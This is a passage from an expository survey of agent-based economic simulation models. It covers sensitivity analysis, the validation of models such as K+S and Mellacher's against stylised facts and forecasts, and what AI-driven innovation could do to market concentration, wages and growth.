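The laggard's gain from inventing is a small example. Let sigma be either 0.0115 or 0.023 and the propensity either 0.02 or 0.04, with all four combinations equally likely. For the firm with 100 workers and the low sigma, the expected quarterly gain is 0.117% at the low propensity and 0.201% at the high one, an average of 0.159%. With the high sigma, the gains are 0.234% and 0.402%, an average of 0.318%. The variance of the two averages is 59% of the total variance. The table gives the shares for this case and two others.

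| Case | Sigma alone | Propensity alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, either parameter may double | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 1,000 workers, either parameter may double | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 100 workers, sigma may rise by only 10% | 3% | 97% | 0.2% |

The last row differs from the first only in the range for sigma, yet the ranking reverses. A Sobol index therefore depends on the modeller's choice of ranges as well as on the model.

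Calculating the indices takes far more runs than is practical with a large simulation, so modellers usually calculate them on a metamodel, a fast approximation of the simulation. The surrogates that help to find good parameter values work in a similar way. A common choice is kriging, which geologists developed to estimate ore deposits from a few samples. It predicts the result for an untried combination of parameter values from an overall trend plus a correction based on nearby simulated combinations, giving more weight to closer ones.

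### Ninety-three parameters in the K+S model

*A complexity view on the future of work* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) applied all of these methods to the multi-sector K+S model, in which industries appear and disappear. It tested 93 parameters and starting values. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take about 10^28 runs.

They began with Morris screening along ten paths, which produced 940 combinations of parameter values, and ran each combination three times to reduce the influence of chance. The outcomes were unemployment, hiring, firing, the Gini index of inequality, and concentration among machine makers and among makers of consumer goods. For the kriging metamodels, they chose combinations with a Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are combinations and uses every slice once, so even a small sample covers each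 range evenly. They ran each combination 5 to 20 times and measured the outcomes between periods 200 and 400.

Screening identified 64, 29 or 12 of the 93 parameters as influential, depending on how strict the statistical test was. Dosi and colleagues fitted metamodels to the full set and to each of the smaller sets, then averaged the total indices. The table shows the ten largest influences on unemployment.

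| Parameter | Index | Value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at which customers move to more competitive firms | 0.225 | 1 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Productivity of capital in machine-making | 0.145 | 1 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Job applications per unemployed worker | 0.137 | 10 | 1 to 20 |
| Limit on how fast a firm can add machines | 0.132 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Largest possible gain from one innovation | 0.095 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
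| Unsold stock that firms aim to hold | 0.063 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Most capital a new consumer-goods firm can start with | 0.058 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Largest technical lead of a new machine maker | 0.053 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Cash of new consumer-goods firms | 0.049 | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| Chance of a new generation of machines | 0.046 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

Dosi and colleagues conclude that competition between firms affects unemployment far more than technology does. Unemployment was highest when customers switched firms quickly and the unemployed sent few applications, and lowest when customers switched slowly and the unemployed sent many.

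The ranking supports this conclusion only weakly. Four of the ten parameters describe technology: the productivity of capital in machine-making, the largest gain from an innovation, the lead of new machine makers and the chance of a new generation. Their total indices add up to 0.34, more than the index for customers' switching speed, although this sum is rough because total indices can count the same interaction twice. The ranking also depends on how widely each parameter was varied, and the switching speed varied 25-fold while the largest gain from an innovation varied only threefold.

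The metamodel of unemployment also fits poorly. At its highest point it predicts an unemployment rate above 110%, and at the model's normal settings its 95% interval runs from −13% to 40%. A metamodel this approximate can separate large influences from negligible ones, but it can't rank parameters with indices of 0.13 and 0.14.

The search capabilities for innovation and imitation, which were varied between 0.05 and 0.20, are not among the ten largest influences on any of the six outcomes. This suggests that if AI only made K+S firms' research succeed more often, within that range, it would change employment and concentration less than many other parameters do. The possible size of an innovation mattered more, which fits Dawid and Hepp's finding that large steps in machine quality concentrate markets more than small ones.

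The research budget did affect concentration among machine makers, where it had the third-largest index, at 0.17. The market became less concentrated when every firm had a larger budget and more concentrated when firms approached more new customers. The largest influence, at 0.38, was the shape of the distribution used for a random draw. According to the text, this draw governs imitation, but according to the parameter table it governs the technology of new firms, as in the 2010 K+S model. If the table is right, concentration among machine makers depends most on how good new firms' starting technology is. Among makers of consumer goods, the largest influences were the cash of new firms, the minimum number of basic industries and the sales share below which an industry closes.

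### Wages and the limits of a tested range

A sensitivity analysis can't reveal effects outside the ranges it covers. In the K+S study, the parameter for how much of national productivity growth is passed on to wages varied only between 0.95 and 1.05, so wages kept up with productivity in nearly every run. The results therefore apply only to economies where wages keep up with productivity.

Besides the Fordist labour market, Dosi and colleagues describe a version they call Competitive. In it, wages respond more to unemployment and only partly follow average productivity, and firms can dismiss workers whenever they shrink, not only when they are losing money. Unemployment averaged 22% over 100 runs of the Competitive version, compared with 7% in the Fordist version. This gives some support to the claim that automation destroys jobs unless wages follow productivity. But the Competitive version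 changes several rules at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them raised unemployment.

Terranova and Turco changed only the wage rule. In their baseline, wages rise by 1% for every 1% rise in productivity, and they lowered this to 0.9% to represent weaker trade unions. Unemployment rose from 4% to 22%, the average markup from 6% to 51% and the profit share from 14% to 32%, while growth barely changed. The concentration index fell slightly, from 129 to 114. In this model, then, the labour share can fall sharply without any rise in concentration, which suggests that neither should be used as a measure of the other.

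Growth held up because the government paid benefits to the unemployed, who kept spending. When Terranova and Turco also removed the benefits, unemployment reached 67% and final output fell to 8% of its baseline level. They report that removing benefits did much less damage when wages followed productivity fully. Testing benefits only in the baseline would therefore have greatly understated their importance when wages lag.

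Terranova and Turco's tests of knowledge spillovers show the same kind of interaction. Spillovers are the part of one firm's research that others can learn from. Raising them from 0.1 to 1 changed almost nothing, because small firms do too little research of their own to absorb what others know. When Terranova and Turco also gave every firm full ability to absorb others' research, growth rose from 0.33% to 0.52% per period and the profit share fell from 14% to 11%. Concentration rose from 129 to 202, which is still low and equivalent to about 50 equal firms. In Delli Gatti and colleagues' later version of the model, slower copying between machine makers likewise concentrated the market only when buyers also chose carefully and suffered from knowledge gaps.

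Terranova and Turco tried other values for the markup that machine makers charge and found no significant differences in the results.

### Automation with and without entry

Dawid and Neugart changed the setting of their model by allowing or blocking entry and by making firms or workers alike or different, and ran each version 50 times. They did not search their parameters systematically.

Their result for wage inequality held throughout. Better machines made wages more equal and better workers made them less equal, whether or not firms could enter, offered the same pay or employed people with the same education. Almost all of the change happened inside firms. Machines take over the least demanding and worst-paid tasks, so the workers who remain do similar jobs for similar pay. (The measure counts only people with jobs, so it leaves out those whom the machines displaced.)

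Two other results depend on whether new firms can enter: whether better machines raise or lower real wages, and whether better machines or better workers raise output more. A forecast of AI's effect on wages in an industry therefore needs an assumption about entry, and a modeller has to vary it to see its effect on the result.

Dawid and Neugart did not vary the size of the improvement in machines or workers, about 2% per task, or the total sum buyers spent on the industry. With a larger improvement, which AI might bring, firms could move several tasks to machines at once, and the balance between cheaper goods and fewer jobs could shift.

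### Mellacher's three counterfactuals

Mellacher compared the baseline with three alternative histories: the antitrust rule stays in force after 1980, technological opportunities grow faster, or the distance penalty on copying is zero. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs of each. Output, wages and profits are relative to the baseline, calculated from the average logarithms he reports.

| | Baseline | Lasting antitrust | More opportunities | No distance penalty |
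|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth after 1980, per quarter | 0.54% | 0.59% | 0.54% | 1.12% |
| Owners' final share of income | 19.5% | 12.7% | 18.7% | 5.6% |
| Final number of industries | 112 | 110 | 120 | 37 |
| Final output | 1 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 361 |
| Final real wages | 1 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 427 |
| Final real profits | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 88 |
| Trends of declining dynamism reversed | – | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

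Mellacher ranks antitrust first because it reverses seven of the ten trends. Concentration, markups and profits no longer rise, the labour share no longer falls, and rising concentration no longer goes together with a falling labour share. The productivity gap also stops widening, and firms' growth rates stop converging. The effect on firm entry is unclear, and job reallocation and young firms' share of employment still decline. Without the distance penalty, antitrust reverses only the trends in markups, profits and the labour share.

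Removing the penalty reduces inequality more than lasting antitrust does, lowering the owners' share of income by 13.9 percentage points compared with 6.8. But lasting antitrust reverses more trends. This holds even when markups, profits and the labour share are counted once, since they are a single result in this model. Antitrust then reverses five trends and removing the penalty reverses one.

The result does depend on the timeline. Lifting the limit on market shares in 1980 sets off much of the change in the baseline, and this doesn't happen if the limit stays in place. The runs without a penalty still lift the limit in 1980, so concentration can still rise afterwards, however easily firms copy one another.

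The two experiments also differ in length, since lasting antitrust departs from the baseline only in the final 168 quarters, while the runs without a penalty depart from it in all 1,108. The extra growth compounds over that whole period, so output ends up 361 times as high. Even the owners are 88 times as rich as in the baseline, although their share of income is much smaller. Mellacher warns that the levels in these runs are far from those in the other scenarios and in the real world, and he treats them only as a sign of the direction of change.

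A fairer comparison would vary both policies in 1980, with four sets of runs covering every combination of keeping or dropping the antitrust rule and keeping or removing the penalty on copying. The runs that keep the rule but remove the penalty would show whether antitrust still matters when copying is easy. Nobody has run this comparison. Penalties between 0 and 150.4 should also be tested, since the effect of halving the penalty may be very different from half the effect of removing it.

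Individual runs also vary around the average. The owners' share has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points in the antitrust runs, compared with 2.7 in the baseline. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen run with lasting antitrust has a lower owners' share than a randomly chosen baseline run about nine times in ten.

### Whether antitrust really speeds up growth

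With lasting antitrust, growth is 9% faster, wages are 30% higher and profits are 25% lower. Mellacher concludes that antitrust creates a conflict of interest between workers and owners, but no trade-off between efficiency today and innovation tomorrow. This contradicts the Schumpeterian argument by the economists Gregory Sidak and David Teece that large firms drive innovation.

The conclusion depends on an assumption he didn't vary, that firms always employ 2% as many researchers as production workers. A firm that has been split by the government, or expects to be, therefore does as much research for its size as before. Mariam Vaziri, whose work he cites, found that stronger antitrust enforcement went along with more entry and faster productivity growth, but also with lower R&D investment. The model can't reproduce a fall in research intensity.

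The elasticities give a rough estimate of how far the propensity would have to fall to cancel the extra growth. For laggards with 100 workers, a fall of about 10% would be enough, because it would lower the gain from inventing by 8%. For laggards with 1,020 workers, it would have to fall by about a third. These figures ignore copying and changes in firm size, but they suggest that the result is fairly robust if antitrust leaves behind large firms and less so if it leaves behind small ones.

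### Results that appear whatever changes

Young firms lose ground and job reallocation slows in every one of Mellacher's scenarios. These results are robust, but they don't help identify the causes of declining dynamism, because the model produces them with or without antitrust and with or without the penalty. He suggests this may be because industries in the model never die. Old ones shrink when new ones appear, but none disappears as videocassette recorder manufacturing did. If industries could disappear, their workers would have to find new jobs, often in young firms. The two trends might then differ between scenarios, which would make them useful for testing explanations of declining dynamism.

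He tested only one change to a behavioural rule, making firms copy the rival just above them instead of the leader. All ten trends remained, but the change is mild. Suppose the leader's productivity is 1, a firm with 100 workers is at 0.95 and its nearest better rival is at 0.96. If the penalty now applies to the distance to that rival, the firm copies successfully in 11% of quarters instead of 3.4%, but each success raises its productivity by 1.1% instead of 5.3%. Its expected gain from copying falls from 0.18% to 0.12% a quarter.

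The check also shows only whether each trend appears, not how strong it is. A rule could leave all ten trends in place and still halve the rise in the owners' share of income.

### What nobody varied

Of the 22 values in Mellacher's parameter table, the counterfactuals change the distance penalty and the two that control technological opportunities. The other three fitted values varied only during the fit. The remaining 16 stayed the same in all of the calibrated runs:

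- the R&D propensity and the share of researchers who look for inventions
- the capabilities for invention, for imitation and for imitation by entrepreneurs
- the average of the invention draw
- the chance of founding an industry and entrepreneurs' savings rate
- the growth of the workforce and the parameter for antitrust splits
- the six starting values, including the numbers of workers and entrepreneurs

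These include most of the parameters through which AI would enter the model. The 2021 version did test some of them, including the invention capability, but it used a larger sigma and a much smaller penalty, so its results may not carry over.

Some of the work needs no new simulations, because the 30,000 runs Mellacher made for the fit already vary sigma, the penalty, the target profit rate and the antitrust limit together. If he kept the output, anyone could fit a metamodel to it and calculate Sobol indices for final concentration, growth and the owners' share of income.

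### Mapping where AI raises concentration

A test of AI would have to vary the uncertain parameters of the present economy as well as the effects of AI. One design, using Mellacher's public program, would go as follows:

1. Choose 250 combinations of the R&D propensity, the three capabilities and the distance penalty with a Latin hypercube.
2. Refit sigma for each combination so that growth still matches the data, and drop combinations that can't reproduce the observed income shares.
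3. Run each history up to 2018 with 20 different seeds, and save the state of the economy.
4. Continue each saved economy twice for 80 quarters, once unchanged and once with AI. In the AI version, multiply the invention capability, the imitation capabilities and sigma by factors that also vary between combinations.
5. Record the difference in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the labour share and firm entry between the two continuations.
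6. Repeat everything under different rules. Firms could use one invention a quarter or several, and the distance penalty could depend on the absolute gap or on the percentage gap.
7. Fit a metamodel to the differences, and draw the line where AI's effect on concentration changes sign.

With four versions of the rules, this would take 20,000 full histories, plus the runs needed to refit sigma. Mellacher ran more than 20,000 for the original fit. Continuing the same saved economy twice removes the chance differences that built up before 2018, which would otherwise hide a modest effect.

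The research equations can be used to preview part of such a map. In this example, two firms have 100 workers each, and one is 5% less productive than the other. With the fitted values, the follower just keeps pace when the leader's productivity is 2.2. The table shows how many times easier AI would have to make copying for the follower still to keep pace, depending on how much AI multiplies the invention capability.

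| AI multiplies the invention capability by | Copying must become easier by, one invention a quarter | Copying must become easier by, unlimited inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 5 | 0.9 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 | 0.3 times | 17.7 times |

Under the original rule, a moderate improvement in invention slightly favours the leader. A large improvement favours the follower, who would keep pace even if copying became harder, because both firms then invent in nearly every quarter. Without the limit, the leader's advantage from having all its researchers look for inventions grows with every improvement, so the follower keeps pace only if copying becomes easier at roughly the same rate. Refitting sigma would change the figures in the last column but not this pattern.

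## Testing the models against evidence

A conclusion can hold for every set of parameters tested and still be wrong about the real economy, because all the runs use the same rules. To test the rules, economists have to compare the simulated economy with evidence they did not use to build or fit the model.

### Reproducing stylised facts

Most modellers test their models against stylised facts, which are broad regularities such as the rise in market concentration since 1980. Fagiolo and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The modeller picks the facts to explain, writes rules that might produce them, simulates many runs and checks whether their statistics resemble the real ones. If they do, the modeller changes a tax rate or a rule and treats the result as a policy experiment. The modeller therefore already knows which facts the model must reproduce when choosing its rules.

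Averaged over 1,000 runs, Mellacher's baseline reproduces all ten of the trends that Akcigit and Ates listed, starting after the simulated year 1980. The model also reproduces the typical life cycle of a manufacturing industry, which Mellacher checked on the first new industry in the baseline runs. The number of firms rises quickly, falls and then levels off, while the price falls and output rises.

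The model was almost bound to produce a falling price. Its firms never adopt a worse technique, so their labour costs per unit can only fall, and the profit ceiling limits markups to about a third of costs. The price must therefore be below its starting level once productivity has risen by a third, which takes about 13 years at the baseline's growth rate after 1980. The rise and fall in the number of firms is a better test because no single rule guarantees it.

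Even so, Chang's model produces the same pattern without a distance penalty, because inefficient newcomers run out of money. Data on new firms could distinguish the two models. Successful entrants in Mellacher's model start with a rival's technique but few workers, so they should be small and productive, whereas many of Chang's entrants should be unproductive from the start.

In real industries, prices fall and output grows quickly at first and more slowly later. Mellacher reports that the model reproduces these two patterns only in some periods. In the simulation, the falling number of firms reduces research staff, which slows productivity growth. But concentration also holds back output while firms are leaving, so output growth can pick up again once the shakeout is over. The model also cannot represent improvements in product quality.

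One hope for AI is that it will revive research where progress has slowed. A model in which technical progress does not reliably slow as industries mature can't show how much there is to revive. To produce a slowdown, Mellacher suggests making progress weaker or rarer in mature industries, perhaps because good ideas run out or because a monopolist has less reason to look for them.

### What ten matching trends are worth

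If each simulated trend were equally likely to rise or fall, a model would match ten independent trends by chance about once in 1,024 tries. But markups, profits and the labour share count as one result here, and the link between concentration and the labour share follows from those two moving in opposite directions, which leaves seven trends. Two of these, the trends in young firms' jobs and in job reallocation, appear in every scenario Mellacher ran, which leaves five. A model would match all five by chance once in 32 tries, or once in 16 without concentration, which depends heavily on the end of the antitrust rule.

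These odds are only a rough guide because real trends are not coin tosses, but they show how much of the apparent support comes from counting related results separately.

A fact helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The widening productivity gap helps because it appears in the baseline but not when strict antitrust continues. None of the ten facts can separate the baseline from the version with faster-growing technological opportunities, since both reproduce all ten.

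Mellacher's measures of some facts also make the match looser than it sounds. For example, he counts new firms per quarter, but the fact concerns the entry rate, which economists usually measure as new firms divided by existing ones. The two can move differently if the number of existing firms changes. He also checks the direction of each trend but not its size. Fagiolo and colleagues use a scale of empirical validity on which level 1 is qualitative agreement with large-scale patterns and level 2 is quantitative agreement. The model is at level 1 on the ten trends and reaches level 2 on growth and top incomes, which Mellacher fitted it to match.

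### Several causes for the same trends

Other models reproduce many of the same facts with different causes.

| Modellers | Main cause | Facts reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and Ates | Knowledge spreads more slowly | 6 of 10 |
| Reiter, 2019 | Knowledge spreads more slowly | At least 3 of 10 |
| Delli Gatti and colleagues | Copying gets harder and knowledge gaps cost more | 6 of 10 |
| Mellacher | Strict antitrust ends | 10 of 10 |

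The first two counts come from Mellacher's literature review. Akcigit and Ates also argue that slower diffusion could account for their other four facts. Dawid and Hepp did not test their model against the list, but their new technological regime, in which machines improve in large steps, also concentrates markets.

Counting how many facts each model matches is a poor way to choose between models. For example, the model of Delli Gatti and colleagues does not reproduce the fall in firm entry because it keeps the number of firms fixed, so this failure is not evidence against slower copying.

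More detailed data could separate the causes. If the end of strict antitrust is responsible, the trends should be strongest in industries where the old rules held leading firms back. An industry with twenty firms of similar size in 1980 had no firm near Mellacher's 15% limit, so lifting the limit should have changed little there at first. Countries that kept strict enforcement should also have avoided much of the rise in concentration.

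If diffusion has slowed, laggards should take longer to catch up. Testing this would require comparing firms of the same size that start equally far behind, because larger firms copy faster in most of these models. Even then, the comparison would not cleanly separate Mellacher's explanation from that of Akcigit and Ates, because Mellacher's baseline includes slower diffusion as well as the end of antitrust. Its copying penalty depends on the absolute productivity gap, and productivity rises about 2.5-fold between 1980 and the end of the run. A firm 5% behind its leader at the end therefore faces a penalty about 2.5 times as large as in 1980. Its rate of copying falls by about 60% if it has stayed the same size, or by about 16% if it has grown in line with the workforce. Finding slower diffusion in real data would therefore not count against his baseline.

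A new technological regime should have visible effects on pay. In Dawid and Hepp's simulations, firms with well-educated staff buy the best machines, and the gap in productivity and wages between them and other firms widens. In Mellacher's model, all workers earn the same hourly wage, so it cannot explain differences in pay between firms. If those differences grew mainly in industries that bought the new machines, that would support the third explanation without ruling out the others.

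National growth is much weaker evidence. Lasting antitrust raises simulated productivity growth after 1980 by only 0.05 points a quarter, less than the standard deviation of 0.07 points between baseline runs. With only one observed growth rate for the United States since 1980, we could not tell from that rate alone whether the country is more like the baseline economy or the one with lasting antitrust.

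### Comparing causes in simulated and real data

Guerini and Moneta (2016), in *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*, argue that reproducing observed statistics is weak evidence for a model because many causal structures can generate the same ones. For example, concentration and profits could rise together because concentration raises profits, because profits pay for expansion, or because a change in the law raises both. A policy that works in one of these cases may fail in another.

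Their test compares estimated causes in five steps:

1. Choose some variables and put the real and simulated series in comparable form.
2. Check that the simulated series have stable statistical properties over time and across runs.
3. Estimate a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all of them.
4. Use the prediction errors to work out which variables affect which within the same quarter.
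5. Count how often an estimated effect has the same sign in the simulated and real data.

The fourth step is the difficult one. When investment and GDP both come out higher than predicted in the same quarter, either may have raised the other. If all shocks were normally distributed, both explanations would fit the data equally well. With other distributions they usually don't. If investment is the cause, subtracting its effect from the surprise in GDP leaves a remainder that is independent of investment, while subtracting GDP's apparent effect from the surprise in investment leaves a remainder that still depends on GDP. Guerini and Moneta use an algorithm based on this difference. It assumes that there are no causal loops within a quarter, so investment can affect GDP in the same quarter, or GDP can affect investment, but not both.

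They applied the test to a 2015 version of the K+S model, using American data on consumption, investment, unemployment, GDP, prices and the interest rate from 1959 to 2014. The model matched 74% or 79% of the signs, depending on how they estimated the equations. When they counted only statistically significant effects, it matched 80% and 65%.

A coin toss would match about half the signs, so the model does better than chance. Some signs are easy to match, though, because high consumption in one quarter predicts high consumption in the next in almost any economy. The score also doesn't measure size. American unemployment stayed between about 3% and 11% over the period, while the authors plot a typical simulated run on a scale that reaches 50%. They also had to drop three of their 100 runs because investment fell to zero.

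The test doesn't suit Mellacher's questions. Its second step requires series whose properties stay the same over time, but the ten trends are a one-off change that began around 1980. The six variables also leave out concentration and entry.

Martinoli, Moneta and Pallante (2024), in *Calibration and validation of macroeconomic simulation models by statistical causal search*, also use the same idea to choose parameters. Their model is a version of K+S with an energy sector and a climate. They drew 200 combinations of parameter values, ran each 200 times and compared the immediate effects of shocks with those in American data from 1973 to 2021. They then repeatedly removed the worst combination until the rest were statistically indistinguishable, which left only one.

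The surviving version has a search capability of 0.76, compared with 0.3 in the original, and its productivity draws range up to 14% instead of 8%. This is rare evidence on the research parameters, and it suggests that inventions are larger and more frequent than modellers usually assume, but it is not very firm. The surviving version's average distance from the American data was 0.0268, compared with 0.0275 for the runner-up and 0.5 for the worst. The procedure could separate the top two because it averaged over 200 runs of each. But it compared every version with a single estimate from 193 American quarters, and any error in that estimate would affect which version was chosen.

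To validate the surviving version, Martinoli and colleagues tabulated which of seven shocks had a significant effect on which of seven variables, in the simulation and in American data. The two tables agreed in 35 of 49 cells, or 71.4%, but 30 of those 35 cells were empty in both, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The American table has 16 effects. The simulation reproduced five of them and added three that the American data lack. A model in which no shock affected anything would have scored 67.3%. If the simulation's eight effects had been placed at random, five or more would have matched American effects about 6% of the time. That figure doesn't account for the procedure having already matched up the shocks to make the two tables as similar as possible. None of the simulated shocks had a significant immediate effect on GDP.

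### Measuring how surprising the real data are

Another kind of test uses simulated series from the model to estimate how likely each movement is after a given recent history, then measures how improbable the real series is under those probabilities.

Suppose that in the real data, growth rose eight times and fell twice in the ten quarters that followed a rise. In model A, a rise follows a rise 80% of the time, and in model B 50% of the time. Each real movement gets a score of −log₂(probability), so an unlikely one scores higher:

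model A: 8 × 0.32 + 2 × 2.32 ≈ 7.2

model B: 10 × 1 = 10

A lower score is better. The difference of 2.8 means the real sequence is about seven times as probable under model A (2^2.8 ≈ 7).

This method uses the order of events, which averages and correlations partly discard. It also needs only simulated data, not a likelihood formula. In *An empirical validation protocol for large-scale agent-based models*, Barde and van der Hoog (2017) point out that most estimation methods need new simulations throughout the search for parameter values, which can be impractical for a large model. They propose a protocol for such models and apply it to Eurace@Unibi.

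The score ranks models but can't show that the best one is good. It also requires long series for training and testing. Entry and concentration figures are often annual, which gives about 40 observations per industry since 1980.

### Forecasting

The hardest test to pass by adjusting the model is to predict data that nobody used to build it. The economist fits the model to data up to some date, simulates the following years and compares the result with what happened. The usual measure of error is:

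error = √(average of (forecast − actual value)²)

A common benchmark is a first-order autoregression, which predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's growth and a constant. It uses almost no economic theory, so if a complicated model can't forecast better, there is little reason to think it captures how the economy moves.

Sebastian Poledna and colleagues introduced this test to agent-based macroeconomics in 2023 with a model of Austria. They used national accounts and other real data to set the initial state of its firms and households, and its short-term forecasts were competitive with those of statistical models and the equilibrium models that central banks use.

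Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended this model with a housing market and more detailed households. They fitted seven parameters, four with neural networks and three by comparing forecast errors. They made three-year forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017, with 1,000 simulations each. Overall, their model beat the autoregression and the Poledna model, the latter in 33 of the 38 countries.

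For each country and starting date, they also calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the real data under one model divided by the probability of the same data under the other. About 65% of these 760 comparisons favoured the new model, a clear but not overwhelming advantage. The comparisons also overlap, because forecasts that start one quarter apart share 11 of their 12 quarters.

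Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the Poledna model as open-source software, *BeforeIT.jl*, and tested a variant of it on EU countries, with forecasts starting between 2010 and 2019. At a one-year horizon, the agent-based model predicted investment better than an autoregression in several countries, including the Netherlands and Bulgaria, but in many countries the autoregression did as well or better on GDP and inflation.

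Neither the Poledna model nor its extension contains endogenous innovation. Firms buy inputs, hire, produce, borrow and sell, but they do no research and don't copy one another's techniques. In the version that Wiese and colleagues fitted, a firm's expected demand is:

expected demand = (1 + forecast growth of its sector) × last quarter's demand

The forecast comes from past data, so growth continues largely because it has happened before. The general model also lets each firm adjust its demand forecast and price to its own circumstances, but the fitting procedure set these adjustments to zero in all 38 countries. Firms' individual experience therefore matters less in the version that forecasts best, whereas in a Schumpeterian model the differences between firms produce the results.

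Good forecasts from these models are evidence that agent-based simulation can track a real economy, but they don't support any claim about invention, copying or concentration. Wiese and colleagues list K+S among the models designed to reproduce stylised facts rather than to forecast.

An economist could test a Schumpeterian model in a similar way by starting each industry with the real sizes and productivities of its firms in 2000, running the model to 2018 and comparing the predicted market shares, entry and productivity gaps with the real ones. The benchmark would be a forecast that every market share stays the same. Mellacher's runs can't be tested this way because they start from an invented economy.

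### AI and the limits of the historical record

Mellacher fitted one value of sigma and one distance penalty to two centuries of growth. Electricity, mass production and computers all arrived in that time, but the model treats them as the same steady stream of small improvements. If AI changes how often firms invent or how easily they copy, the fit can show where the economy starts but not how large the change will be.

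Earlier technologies could provide evidence on how much AI might change the model's parameters. An economist could fit the model separately to the decades before and after electrification, or before and after computers, and see whether sigma or the copying parameters changed. The size of any changes would suggest a range to try for AI, and if the parameters stayed much the same, assuming a large shift from AI would need strong direct evidence.

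The most recent data used in the tests above are from early 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so the tests can't show whether the models describe an economy in which firms use generative AI.

Growth data will take a long time to settle the question unless the effect is large. Average quarterly growth over the 168 quarters after 1980 has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points across Mellacher's runs. If growth varies independently from quarter to quarter, the standard deviation for the 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026 would be about 0.22 points. AI would have to raise quarterly growth from 0.54% to about 1% to produce a difference of two standard deviations. Some of the spread reflects lasting differences between runs, so a smaller effect might be visible when an economy is compared with its own past. Real recessions, which the model barely represents, would make any effect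 harder to see.

Data on firms should change sooner, though not all at once. If AI made copying easier, Mellacher's model would produce more successful entrants immediately. Concentration would respond more slowly, because an entrant can expand only as fast as its revenue allows. Even at the model's maximum profit rate of 33%, an entrant needs about two years to grow from 10 workers to 100. So if entry rose but concentration did not fall in the first year or two, that would not be evidence against the model.

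Figures on young workers' jobs would test a different set of models. Mellacher's workers have no age, skill or experience, so his model can't predict which workers lose their jobs. Dawid and Neugart's workers learn demanding tasks on the job, and a modeller could treat the least skilled as beginners. But all firms in that model have the same access to new machines, and none does research. Wiese and colleagues give each person an age and an occupation status, but their firms don't invent or divide production into tasks that machines could take over. Explaining both concentration and young people's employment would require a model that combines these features.

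Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't can mistake the effect of firm size for an effect of AI. Suppose firms with 1,000 workers adopt AI, firms with 100 workers don't, and AI has no effect. With Mellacher's fitted values, the large firms' own inventions raise their productivity by 0.43% a quarter, and the small firms' by 0.12%. The adopters' productivity would grow more than a percentage point a year faster because they are larger.

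Indirect inference, which Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona list among the standard calibration methods, can help separate the effect of AI from that of other mechanisms. The economist runs the same regression, for instance of productivity growth on AI use and firm size, on real and simulated firms. Running it on a simulation with AI switched off shows how large a coefficient the other mechanisms produce by themselves. The economist then raises the adopters' invention capability, imitation capability or sigma until the simulated coefficients match the real ones. Finally, the economist can test the model against entry rates and market shares, which are left out of the fit.

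## Simulation compared with equilibrium growth models

Most economists who study growth and market power use equilibrium models rather than simulations. In these models, firms and households choose the best plan they can given their expectations, and the economist solves equations for the outcome instead of averaging many simulated runs.

### Slower diffusion between two firms

Akcigit and Ates explain declining dynamism with a model in which two established firms compete in each industry. One firm, the leader, may have a better technique than the other, the laggard. They compete on price, so the leader charges no more than the laggard's cost per unit and takes the whole market. If their techniques are equally good, competition removes their profits. The laggard can catch up through its own research or by gaining the leader's knowledge, which spreads to it at random at a rate called the diffusion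 rate.

A stripped-down version shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a leader can be only one step ahead. Each of two level firms pulls ahead at a rate x per year. A laggard catches up through research at a rate y and through diffusion at a rate d. In the long run, as many industries gain a leader each year as lose one, so:

share of industries with a leader = 2x ÷ (2x + y + d)

The table uses illustrative rates of 0.1 for x and 0.05 for y, and a leader that is 25% more productive than the laggard. It leaves out research staff.

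| | Diffusion rate 0.15 | Diffusion rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries with a leader | 50% | 67% |
| Average Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average markup | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Profit share | 10% | 13.3% |
| Labour share | 90% | 86.7% |
| Average productivity gap | 10% | 13.3% |

This single change produces six of the ten facts, namely the five trends in the lower rows and the link between rising concentration and a falling labour share. If x and y stay the same, a lower d raises the share of industries with a leader whatever rates are chosen, whereas a simulation can show this only for the values tried.

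Akcigit and Ates call this change in the mix of industries the composition effect, and separate it from the incentive effect, which is how firms respond to the concentration they face. When knowledge spreads slowly, a lead lasts longer and is worth more, so level firms have a reason to do more research, but fewer industries have level firms. Growth can therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Mellacher's model has no such incentive effect because its firms have a fixed R&D propensity.

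Slower diffusion could also help explain the remaining facts, such as the fall in entry, because someone with little hope of catching the leader has less reason to enter.

The model achieves this clarity by keeping the industry very simple. It has only two established firms, so it can't represent a shakeout from forty firms to ten. It also assumes that firms know the odds of catching up or being caught and plan accordingly.

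### Automation and weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They start from a model by Joseph Zeira, in which output growth per worker is:

growth = growth of technology ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

If technology improves by 1% a year, automating a third of tasks gives growth of 1.5%, and automating half gives 2%. Capital's share of income equals the share of tasks automated, so growth and capital's share should both have risen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. In the United States, both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

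Aghion and colleagues resolve this by making tasks hard to substitute for one another. Output then depends on the tasks the economy does worst, and a task that machines do cheaply takes a shrinking share of spending. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, their formula becomes:

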